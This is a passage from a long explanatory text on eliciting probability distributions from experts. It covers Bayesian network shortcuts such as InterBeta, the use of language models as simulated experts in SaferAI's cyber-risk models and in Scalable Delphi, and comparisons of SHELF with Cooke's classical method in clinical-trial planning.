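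The experts judged the effect on lung function directly and then had to link it to the effect on attacks. They found the concordance probability difficult to judge until the facilitator rephrased it as the chance that one effect would be above its median if the other was. The group tentatively chose 0.7. After seeing plots of simulated values, it rejected 0.8 because the link was too strong and 0.5 because it implied no link. At 0.7, the probability that both effects exceed their medians is 35%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

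The team calculated a 4% chance of success. The chance would have been 41% if the company had required only a 30% reduction in attacks, with no requirement for lung function. Holzhauer and colleagues don't report the chance assuming independent effects, so it is unclear how much the concordance question changed the result.

The trials failed, and their results essentially ruled out both targets. The experts had almost ruled out the lung function target but had thought the target for attacks reasonably possible. Holzhauer and colleagues take this as support for elicitation but warn against reading much into one example. The example is even weaker evidence about the dependence, because one drug gives only one pair of effects, which cannot show whether 0.7 was right. The experts also had evidence that did not exist four years earlier, when Novartis decided to run the trials. The assessment took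 about two months.

### Tables of conditional probabilities

A Bayesian network consists almost entirely of dependencies between variables, drawn as arrows from causes to effects. Each effect has a table with one row for every combination of its causes' states, and each row gives the probabilities of the effect's states for that combination. Graziadio and Wilson used SHELF to supply the probabilities for a Bayesian network in their study of the urine test.

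If an effect has three causes with three states each, its probability table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rows. If the effect also has three states, the table holds 81 probabilities. The experts must judge two per row, or 54 in all, because each row adds up to 1. A fourth cause with three states would triple these numbers. No panel could hold a full workshop on every entry, so analysts ask about a few rows and fill in the rest by formula. *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Wisse, van Gosliga and colleagues, 2008) describes an early method in which the number of judgements grows only in proportion to the number of causes.

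*Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) tested a newer method called InterBeta. It describes a table of probabilities for household food security in the Australian state of Victoria. A household's food security can be high, marginal, low or very low. Its causes are physical access to food (good or poor), food availability (good or poor) and income (high, moderate or low), so the table has 12 rows of four probabilities, 48 in all.

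With InterBeta, the experts judge only the best row, where every cause is in its most favourable state, and the worst. Suppose they give 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% for the best row and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the worst. The program fits a beta distribution to each row by treating the four states as equal slices of the range from 0 to 1. The fitted constants a and b are about 0.6 and 1.2 for the best row and 1.6 and 0.9 for the worst.

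Every other row gets a weight, w, from 0 for the worst row to 1 for the best. For a household with poor access (0), good availability (1) and moderate income (0.5), the average is 0.5. The program then mixes the constants:

- a = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1
- b = 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05

Cutting this new distribution into four slices gives about 23%, 26%, 26% and 25%. Experts can also name the most important cause and rate the others relative to it, such as 80% as important, and the program then uses a weighted average. This version assumes that causes do not reinforce or cancel one another. If they do, experts have to set the weights row by row, which saves much less work.

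### How closely the formulas match full tables

Barons and colleagues gave InterBeta a few of the answers from two tables that experts had already completed using the IDEA protocol, then compared its output with the rest. Five experts had filled in the food table, and ten had judged the abundance of honey bees in eight situations. Each exercise took about two days, and the organisers had simplified the bee table to fit the time available.

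With equal weights for the causes, the formula spread the probabilities too evenly in the rows between the extremes. Where an expert thought 90% of households would have high food security, the formula returned 48%. Weighting the causes brought the food table much closer to the experts' answers, while separate weights for each state of each cause added little. But a computer had chosen the weights to fit the completed tables, so the test shows how well the formula could do with ideal weights. Weights chosen by real experts would probably give less accurate results.

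Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, compared InterBeta with two other methods in the same way:

- **Ranked nodes.** Experts choose a rule for combining the causes, a weight for each cause and a variance, usually by trial and error. The method fills each row from a normal curve cut off at both ends.
- **Functional interpolation.** Experts judge every row that combines only the best and worst states of the causes, and the method interpolates between them. Three causes need eight rows.

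The comparison covered 34 expert tables: 11 for bees and seven for food security, counting individual experts and group averages separately, and 16 from a network about polar bears. Blomaard and colleagues measured the gap between tables by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the row where the formula returned 48% instead of 90%, it is about 0.42. They highlighted the largest table, which concerns sea ice and has 72 rows:

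| Method | Numbers from experts | Average divergence | Rows with the same most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, weighted causes | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, weighted states | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| InterBeta, weighted rows | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation, closest version | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

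Blomaard and colleagues recommend InterBeta with weighted causes, which here replaces 288 probabilities with 11 numbers. But it looks more accurate on the ice table than in their other published results. In those, the beta version of functional interpolation was more accurate than InterBeta with weighted causes in 20 of the 23 food and polar bear tables. It also fitted the bee tables perfectly, but only because it requires all eight of their rows. Ranked nodes beat InterBeta with weighted causes in nine of the 16 polar bear tables, though in none of the food tables. InterBeta therefore needs the fewest numbers of the three methods but is not the most accurate. For the food table it needs 11 numbers, while functional interpolation needs 32 of the full 48.

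More judgements did not always help. When Blomaard and colleagues added a middle row to the best and worst rows of the ice table, the divergence rose from 0.23 to 1.03. They treated every number as equally hard to give, although an expert may find a weight or a variance less familiar than a probability. As in the earlier test, a computer chose the best settings for each method.

Experts may never have seen the best or worst case, so Blomaard and colleagues propose a variant, ExtraBeta, in which experts pick a good row and a bad row that they know something about. ExtraBeta often did about as well as InterBeta, provided the two rows were far apart. If one cause dominates, the good row should have that cause at its best and the bad row at its worst.

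### Simplifying the network first

Analysts can also shrink a table before experts judge its probabilities. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, tried five ways of doing this on the anxiety table in a network of heart-disease risks built from 205,087 Spanish health records. The causes of anxiety in the network are high blood pressure, sex, depression and sleep duration, which give the table 24 rows, each needing one probability. These probabilities came from data rather than from experts, so the test has a more reliable benchmark than the two InterBeta studies.

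| Simplification | Probabilities needed | Average error per row (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning: remove one cause | 12 | 2.7 |
| Divorcing: merge two causes into one | 8 | 2.1 |
| Simple canonical model: merge all causes into one yes-or-no condition | 2 | 5.3 |
| Independent causes: each acts through its own mechanism | 9 | 2.3 |
| Grouped causes: causes that interact share a mechanism | 14 | 1.5 |

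The best-known model of independent causes is the noisy OR, which needs one number for each cause: the probability that it would produce the effect alone. If two causes are present and their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the effect is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, because the effect fails to appear only when both causes fail to produce it.

Merging two causes required fewer probabilities and gave a smaller error than treating all four as independent, although Drury and colleagues rank the independent model as more accurate in their discussion. The best merger replaced high blood pressure and sleeping more than nine hours with a single condition that was present only when both were. The best cause to remove was depression. A computer found both by comparing every option with the true table. Experts would have to rely on judgement, and probably few doctors would name depression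 as the least important cause of anxiety. The errors are also larger than they look, because many of the true probabilities are close to zero.

Drury and colleagues advise removing weak causes first, then looking for causes that belong together, and using a formula such as InterBeta if the table is still too large. They cite British government guidance that recommends less formal methods for initial estimates, which then help to select the variables for formal elicitation. An analyst can apply this approach to each table in a network. Barons and colleagues suggest questions to ask before choosing a version of InterBeta, including whether the effect has much influence on the rest of the network. If it has little, eliciting only the best and worst rows may be enough.

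## Language models as stand-in experts

Even a shortened elicitation takes experts' time, and some models need thousands of judgements. Researchers have therefore started asking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for judgements. An analyst gives the system a profile of an expert to imitate, the relevant evidence and a structured question. The system returns an estimate, a range and written reasons. The analyst repeats the question with other profiles and averages the answers. Each combination of language model and profile is called a simulated expert.

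### How SaferAI divided the work

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of the yearly damage from cyberattacks by people using AI. The models, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for separate steps, such as getting into a network.

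The experts had to judge how each of these ten parameters would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular security exercise but nothing harder. They did this for five exercises of increasing difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 sets of answers, all in the IDEA format and with reasons. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They answered alone, discussed their answers online and then answered again. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the work takes up to a month part-time for a single risk model.

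SaferAI therefore used the human panel for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. EFSA would have given human experts the most influential parameters, whereas SaferAI gave them one complete scenario.

SaferAI also left out parameters that AI could hardly change, such as any step that already had at least an 85% probability of success without AI. This is a sensible shortcut because it needs no ranking. Raising a step's probability from 85% to 100% would increase the total risk by at most 18%, while the number of attackers could double or triple. But the rule applies to each step separately, and three such steps together could raise the risk by up to 63%.

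SaferAI simulated the experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five profiles. One was a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by attacking them. SaferAI instructed the model to first analyse the skills that the security exercise required. The model then had to give a plausible low and high value, check for overconfidence and underconfidence, and check what the estimate would mean in practice. SaferAI averaged the five answers. It used a single round because a second had made little difference in early trials.

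One human specialist then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. In a test with a single expert reviewer, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario without AI, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is slight evidence that such a review can work, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing finished estimates can anchor a reviewer.

### Agreement with the human panel

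On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its parameters, so these gaps compound. If three quantities are each 50% too low, the total is 87.5% too low. The human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

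Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which panel was closer. The human answers had faults too. One expert gave a figure a third of the starting value, apparently without taking that value into account. But some of the simulated answers were inconsistent, which can be seen without knowing the true values. They sometimes put the benefit to attackers lower for a more capable AI system, although the instructions stated that it could do everything the weaker one could.

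The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did, and their distribution for total risk had thinner tails. The human experts' distributions had heavier tails for more capable AI systems, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such systems in use. The tails of the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern as capability increased.

Narrow ranges even affected the average risk. In two of the other scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the results implied that the best AI systems of the time would reduce the expected damage. Part of this reduction came from the view, given in the written reasons, that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest came from the ranges, which were often much narrower and more symmetrical than the lopsided ones for the same parameters without AI.

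As an invented example, suppose that without AI there are at least 1, most likely 2 and at most 12 attacks per attacker each year. SaferAI used PERT distributions for quantities, and the PERT mean, which is the expected number of attacks, is (1 + 4 × 2 + 12) / 6 = 3.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 2.2 but gives a range of 1.5 to 3, the mean falls by more than a third, to 2.2, even though the best estimate has gone up.

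### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts more widely in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also contributed to SaferAI's report. In a Delphi study, experts give written estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz used language models for every role, with five expert profiles and a mediator that wrote the summaries.

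Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated experts on questions with known answers. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure how often AI agents solve security problems. They hid one score at a time and asked the simulated experts to predict it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other scores. Two newer open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well.

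When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the benchmarks, so the predictions depended on relevant information, not just on patterns in the numbers. But predicting an agent's score from the scores of similar agents is easier than judging a parameter that nobody has measured. The test also used only one round, so it provides no evidence that the mediator helps.

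Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, an earlier study by SaferAI staff, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware successfully with AI help, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5 points from one panel's but far from the other's, and agreement with human experts is a weak test when the experts disagree this much.

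In the second, SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated panels again came close to the human experts on probabilities but not always on quantities. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher numbers of attackers and attacks than the human experts for the more capable AI systems, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower numbers in SaferAI's own comparison. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the bias by raising every simulated quantity by a fixed percentage.

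On one question, the low estimates came from a misreading. According to the evidence sheet, 30% of victims paid a ransom, and those who did paid $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those victims only, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. SHELF workshop organisers could use language models in this way to test the wording of their questions before experts see them, though this would not replace a trial with people, who may misread different things.

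The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, compared with a human median of 120. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the exercise with observations published after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the human panel would have taken months.

### Why narrow ranges are dangerous

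In the first test by Lorenz and Fritz, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models 400 questions about population statistics, such as how common a health condition is in a certain group. The models' 95% ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, and giving the models more computing time to reason did not consistently improve the results. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that ranges with a stated confidence of 99% contained the right answer 65% of the time on average.

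Margins this narrow can also keep an important parameter out of a workshop. Suppose the importer's analysts set their own margins for three parameters but ask a language model about c, the cost of each spoiled consignment. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best models in the test by Hobor and colleagues, and its 95% ranges contained the true value about 43% of the time. If its errors follow a normal curve, those ranges are about three and a half times too narrow.

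| | Margin for c of 1 | Margin for c of 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way difference for c (€ thousand) | 10 | 2.9 |
| First-order index of c | 35% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of yearly cost (€ thousand) | 8.5 | 6.3 |

With the narrower margin, c ranks only just above the number of consignments. If c were not given a workshop, the final result would understate the uncertainty by a quarter.

Overconfidence distorts the ranking only when it is uneven, but it varies between language models, and Hobor and colleagues found that performance also varied by subject. The risk of distortion is greatest when a list mixes margins from people with margins from language models.

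Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. The analyst asks the language model questions with known answers and divides each error by the width of the stated range. If 95% of these ratios are below 1.8, for example, the analyst extends every new range to 1.8 times its stated width on each side of the best estimate. This works if the new questions resemble the ones with known answers, which is hard to ensure for parameters that nobody has measured. The method also stretches all the ranges by the same factor, so it cannot correct a ranking that is wrong because the language model was more overconfident about some parameters than others.

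### Five answers are not five experts

Averaging several opinions helps most when their errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then tend to cancel out. Simulated experts built on one language model share the same training data, and different language models have learned from much of the same text.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much 15 small models shared errors on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, but the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. Shared training text could explain this, but so could features of the questions or mistakes in the answer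 key.

If n answers have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of r between each pair, the variance of their average is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With r = 0.65, averaging five models reduces the variance by only 28%, whereas averaging five independent sources would reduce it by 80%. Five models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.5. Human experts are not fully independent either, since they read the same journals, but they have experience that nobody has written down.

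Changing the profile affects the answers less than changing the model. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. An analyst who saw only the final answers from one model might mistake the 0.5-point gap for certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

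Better models may not solve this. The commercial models in the tests of ranges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give more accurate estimates. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, and that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers. An analyst choosing models for a panel should therefore consider how much their errors overlap as well as how accurate they are. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a statistical method that learned how to combine 15 models tended to give more weight to those whose errors differed from the others', and a model's own accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

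### A "straw man" in a SHELF exercise

In the summer of 2025, Gosling tested a more modest role for language models: serving as a "straw man", an extra expert whose answers the human experts can compare with their own. He put ten models through SHELF on two questions: how long the largest living giant squid is, and by how much cleaner air would reduce deaths in the UK. The models had to rely only on an evidence dossier, and each answered both questions five times.

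All ten models gave coherent first judgements with sensible reasons. But when they checked and revised their numbers, as the protocol requires, about half sometimes made changes that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. The final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, so the choice of model alone could change the answer by half. One model regularly produced more than 20,000 words, too many to read during a workshop.

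The test measured coherence, not accuracy, but it suggests that a language model can at least follow most of the procedure. Gosling worried mainly about the experts, who may resent the comparison or anchor on a confident answer, so he suggested hiding the model's judgements until the experts have made their own. Sending a confidential dossier to an outside company is another problem, and an update to the model halfway through a project could change its answers.

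### Hopes and gaps

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some participants were wary of simulated experts, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether they could replace human ones. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom are SaferAI staff, find it promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate closely with human estimates and known answers.

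They also describe serious gaps. Nobody has checked simulated estimates of AI risk against real outcomes, and the human panels used for comparison disagree among themselves. Training data can bias the answers. Jackson and colleagues cite *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to obtain distributions from language models, as evidence that the models favour well-documented settings and give inconsistent answers. It is also circular to use language models to judge how dangerous language models are. Even if the estimates were accurate, policymakers might not accept them as they would a human panel's.

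Jackson and colleagues say further research on simulated experts should put comparing models ahead of comparing prompts. This fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the model matters more than the profile.

Simulated experts are best suited to low-ranked parameters, where errors usually do little harm, provided that the margins used for the ranking come from another source. Analysts could use a language model for a quick second opinion on a best estimate when public evidence is available. The model would not have caught the importer's mistake about the number of consignments, because only the sales department knew about the new contract.

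## How well workshops and coarser methods perform

Reserving workshops for the most important parameters makes sense only if workshops produce better distributions than coarser methods, and if rough judgements about the other parameters do little harm to the model's result. The evidence on both points is limited.

### Checking a distribution against the truth

A probability distribution is hard to prove wrong. If an expert gives a 10% probability to values above 50 and the true value turns out to be 60, the expert may have judged badly or been unlucky. A single outcome, such as the failure of the asthma drug, is therefore weak evidence about the method behind the forecast. To test a method, researchers need many judgements about quantities whose true values they can look up.

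Waiting for those values can take years, and analysts often elicit a parameter because nobody will measure it. The usual alternative is to ask seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. If an expert's quartiles are well calibrated, about half of the true answers will fall between the lower and upper quartiles. The distributions also have to be narrow enough to be informative.

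Some scores reward both qualities. One is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the height of the expert's curve at the true value, so lower is better. Suppose two experts expect a value of 10, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 4. If the true value is 10.5, the confident expert scores 1.0 and the cautious one 2.3. If it is 13, the confident expert scores 5.4 and the cautious one 2.6.

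According to *Supplementary material 2*, which describes experiments for the UK health-care protocol, a poor score on general-knowledge questions doesn't show whether people's beliefs were wrong or whether they struggled to express sound beliefs as probabilities. Researchers can still compare two methods by assigning people to them at random, but they may need a prohibitively large number of people.

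### Cooke's classical method

In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical method, each expert, working alone, answers both the seed questions and the real ones. The analyst then pools the experts' distributions, giving more weight to those who did well on the seed questions. The method is one of three protocols that EFSA recommends, alongside SHELF and a form of Delphi.

Suppose experts give quartiles for ten seed questions. Each of the four ranges should contain a quarter of the true answers. If sⱼ is the share that actually falls in range j, the discrepancy is

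D = Σ sⱼ × ln(sⱼ / 0.25)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a discrepancy at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it by comparing 2 × 10 × D to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard reference curve for such discrepancies.

| True answers in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.94 |
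| 6, 1, 1, 2 | 0.11 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.0001 |

The information score is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen threshold. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the three experts in the table had equal information scores, their weights would be about 89%, 11% and almost zero.

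These weights depend partly on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half the time, one of two such experts will score at least twice as high as the other. More questions make bad calibration easier to detect, but ten is a small number. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

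Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies and conclude that performance weights usually give better calibrated and more informative results than equal weights. But the advantage can be small. In another analysis, of 48 datasets, the error from equal weighting was only 3% higher than the error from Cooke's method, which uses performance weights.

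### Testing experts or letting them talk

People who favour seed questions object mainly that SHELF never checks whether its experts judge uncertainty well. Hanea and colleagues argue that validation is nearly impossible without such questions. They also cite research in which experts' credentials and peer recommendations did not predict the quality of their judgements. A SHELF panel chosen for its reputation could therefore agree on a poor distribution without anyone noticing.

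One reply is that seed questions may test the wrong knowledge. They need to resemble the real questions, but analysts are eliciting the real parameters because data are scarce, so similar questions with known answers may be hard to find. Soares and colleagues add that performance weights may favour experts who are well informed but biased. An expert can know the history of a disease well and still be too hopeful about a new drug.

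The other reply is that experts can learn from one another. Cooke's method usually records experts' reasons, but the experts do not debate them before the analyst pools their answers. Weighting the answers cannot correct a misunderstanding, like the one at GSK in which experts had different groups of patients in mind, or share a fact that only one expert knows. Hanea and colleagues report that discussion in IDEA exercises can improve individual judgements and usually improves the group's. Experts tended to stay close to their first answers unless they heard a good reason to change them. But discussion also makes the experts' errors less independent, and there is little evidence on how to weigh that drawback against the benefit.

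The two approaches can be combined. Under IDEA, analysts can weight the answers that experts give after a discussion, and a SHELF group can judge seed questions together, as the motor neurone disease panel did.

### The motor neurone disease comparison

The panel's three consultants had helped develop a new diagnostic test and were helping to plan a trial of it. The test compares electrical activity in pairs of muscles, and the trial would show whether it could detect motor neurone disease six months earlier than the existing criteria. The experts first judged the ten seed questions and five parameters individually online. They then met and judged all of them again as a SHELF group.

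The seed questions covered facts about the most common form of the disease, such as the percentage of patients in Ireland who were male and the number of new cases per 100,000 people in the Faroe Islands. The parameters required different knowledge, of how often the two diagnostic methods would give a positive result. Cooke's method gave no weight to Expert 1, who had rated their own knowledge of both diagnostic methods higher than the other two experts rated theirs. Expert 1 may have been overconfident, or may have understood the diagnostic methods well without knowing such facts about the disease.

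The team scored each method on the seed questions. For a fair test of Cooke's method, the team calculated the weights for each question from the other nine. Williams (2022) later rescored the answers using a different family of curves in the thesis *Subjective Bayesian Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*. Lower scores are better, but the paper and the thesis report logarithmic scores on different scales.

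| | Squared error of median, paper | Squared error of median, thesis | Logarithmic score, paper | Logarithmic score, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 2,677.0 | 48.5 | 3.88 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 21.4 | 45.9 | 2.55 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 23.1 | 40.2 | 2.25 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 29.0 | 37.3 | 2.96 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 3.14 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 12.8 | 34.9 | 2.20 |

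The rankings are weak evidence for either SHELF or Cooke's method because they change easily between the paper and the thesis. SHELF has the best logarithmic score in both, but in the thesis it barely beats Expert 3. Cooke's method has the smallest squared error in the paper, and SHELF has the smallest in the thesis. SHELF's quadratic score is the best of the pooled results in the paper but the worst in the thesis. The rescoring also changed the Cooke weights for Experts 2 and 3 from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.73 and 0.27.

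The squared error is also a poor measure here because the questions use different scales. An estimate 8 percentage points away from the true share of Irish patients who were male (67.5%) has a squared error of 64, but an estimate of double the true rate of new cases in the Netherlands (2.77 per 100,000) has a squared error of less than 8.

The three experts' plausible limits contained the true answer to only one, eight and seven of the ten questions respectively. The SHELF group's limits contained it for nine, even though the group's distributions were often narrower than the individual ones. The limits from equal weighting contained all ten answers, but some of the distributions were very wide. The limits from Cooke's method contained eight. SHELF had some advantage, because the experts were seeing the questions for a second time and had facilitators to explain them.

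Williams also put seven of the questions to seven specialists who had not worked on the test. The limits given by all ten experts contained the true answer in 41 of 79 cases, or 52%. This is direct evidence that specialists can be badly overconfident about their own field.

### From 25 patients to 5,567

The three methods also gave different distributions for the trial's parameters. Equal weighting produced curves with two peaks for all three parameters of the new test. One of these curves made detection rates of about 0.8 and about 1 likely but 0.9 unlikely, which makes no medical sense. SHELF's curves had a single peak and were generally narrower. The SHELF discussion also led experts to change their judgements, which no weighting formula could have done. The experts with lower estimates for the new test raised two of those estimates after a colleague explained how much the types of motor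 neurone disease vary. For the existing criteria, the group lowered its upper limits after considering published data.

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how much better the new test is. The relevant difference is between the share of patients whom only the new test would identify and the share whom only the existing criteria would identify. If that difference halves, the trial has to be roughly four times as large. Williams calculated it from the medians of the pooled distributions and found how many patients would give an 80% chance of detecting it:

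| Method | Difference between the two shares | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.34 | 25 |
| Equal weights | 0.14 | 159 |
| Cooke's method | 0.03 | 5,567 |

The organisers thought they could recruit at most 120 patients, so the trial would look easy under SHELF and impossible under Cooke's method, although the judgements came from the same three people. Part of this gap comes from putting single medians into a formula that is very sensitive to small differences. When Williams fixed the improvement at 10 percentage points and took only one share from the experts, the methods gave sample sizes of 178, 375 and 566 patients for a 90% chance of success.

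None of this shows which trial size was right. SHELF's optimistic answer came from people who had helped develop the test, two of whom had also helped write the grant application, and discussion may have strengthened their shared hopes. Williams had planned to repeat the SHELF exercise with outside specialists, but the pandemic made a meeting impossible. Hanea and colleagues describe the study as the first to test SHELF's performance in this way and call its results very preliminary. With only three experts and one meeting, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people. It does show that how analysts combine judgements can determine whether a project goes ahead.

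### The evidence behind health-care guidance

Bojke, Soares and colleagues at York, who developed the 2021 protocol for UK health care, looked for evidence on a much wider range of choices. Their paper *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) compared 16 guidelines. The guidelines agreed on a few points, such as using five to ten experts, testing the questions beforehand and recording reasons, but disagreed about whether to question experts individually or as a group.

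The team also ran three experiments that avoided the usual problem with seed questions. Participants watched results from a simulated medical problem, so the researchers knew exactly what evidence each person had seen. They could compare the mean and standard deviation of each person's distribution with those the evidence justified.

In one experiment, the team compared formats that fix the ranges and ask for probabilities, such as the roulette method, where people place chips in bins, with formats that fix the probabilities and ask for values, such as quartiles. The two kinds were equally accurate, and participants somewhat preferred the roulette method. O'Hagan and GSK disagree about which format to use, and this result gives neither much support. Another experiment suggested that people can extend what they have learned to a different population without becoming more biased.

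In the third experiment, participants saw a summary of a group's answers and could revise their own. Those who revised were no more or less accurate than those who did not. Bojke and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring individual elicitation, along with the risk of bias in groups and the difficulty of getting busy clinicians together. But the result is weak evidence against SHELF, because participants saw numbers rather than hearing reasons. They also chose whether to revise, so those who did may already have differed from those who did not.

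In 2024 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, compared five protocols. The last one in the table is the York team's.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How it combines judgements | Check on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Facilitated discussion | Group agrees on one distribution | None required |
| Modified Delphi | Written summaries | Average after a fixed number of rounds | None required |
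| Cooke's method | None required | Weighted average | Seed questions |
| IDEA | Discussion or written feedback | Average after a second private round | Seed questions optional |
| Medical Research Council protocol | Little or none, with discussion in special cases | Equally weighted average | Internal and external review |

The task force found "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing between these approaches (Soares et al.), so it based its advice on practical considerations. It suggests SHELF, or a group version of the York protocol, when evidence is scarce, as in rare diseases, because experts in a group can build on one another's knowledge. It suggests the York protocol for urgent decisions.

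It also warns against seeking consensus when the purpose is to decide whether to fund more research, because agreement can hide how much the experts differ. The warning also applies when analysts use a workshop distribution to calculate what further study of a parameter would be worth. If the group has agreed on too narrow a distribution, that value will probably be too low. Analysts can guard against this by repeating the calculation with an average of the private distributions.

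### How much roughness a model can bear

A workshop might improve a distribution without changing the model's result. In a 1990 study (the online copy is dated 2013), Ng and Abramson tested how much precision mattered in Pathfinder, the program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases. Pathfinder's expert had estimated how common each disease was and how likely a patient with each disease was to show each symptom.

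Ng and Abramson added random errors to all the symptom probabilities at once. For each size of error, they made five altered versions of the program and ran 60 cases with known diagnoses through each. They then repeated the test with every disease given the same frequency.

| Standard deviation of the added error | Correct diagnoses, expert's disease frequencies | Correct diagnoses, equal disease frequencies |
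|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 84.7% |
| 0.01 | 87.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.025 | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 73.7% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 42.3% |

Even tiny errors did harm, and one likely reason is that many symptoms are very rare in some diseases. An error of 0.005 turns a probability of 0.001 into 0.006, which makes the symptom six times as likely and can change the diagnosis. The designers had also adjusted some probabilities after the program misdiagnosed several test cases. If those cases were among the 60, almost any change would have looked harmful.

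More reassuringly, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues found in *The Sensitivity of Belief Networks to Imprecise Probabilities* (1996) that large random errors in the probabilities only modestly reduced the performance of networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. They applied the errors to the log odds, so probabilities close to zero usually stayed close to zero. Analysts who make rough estimates of small probabilities should therefore think in multiples, for example by asking whether 0.001 could really be 0.01.

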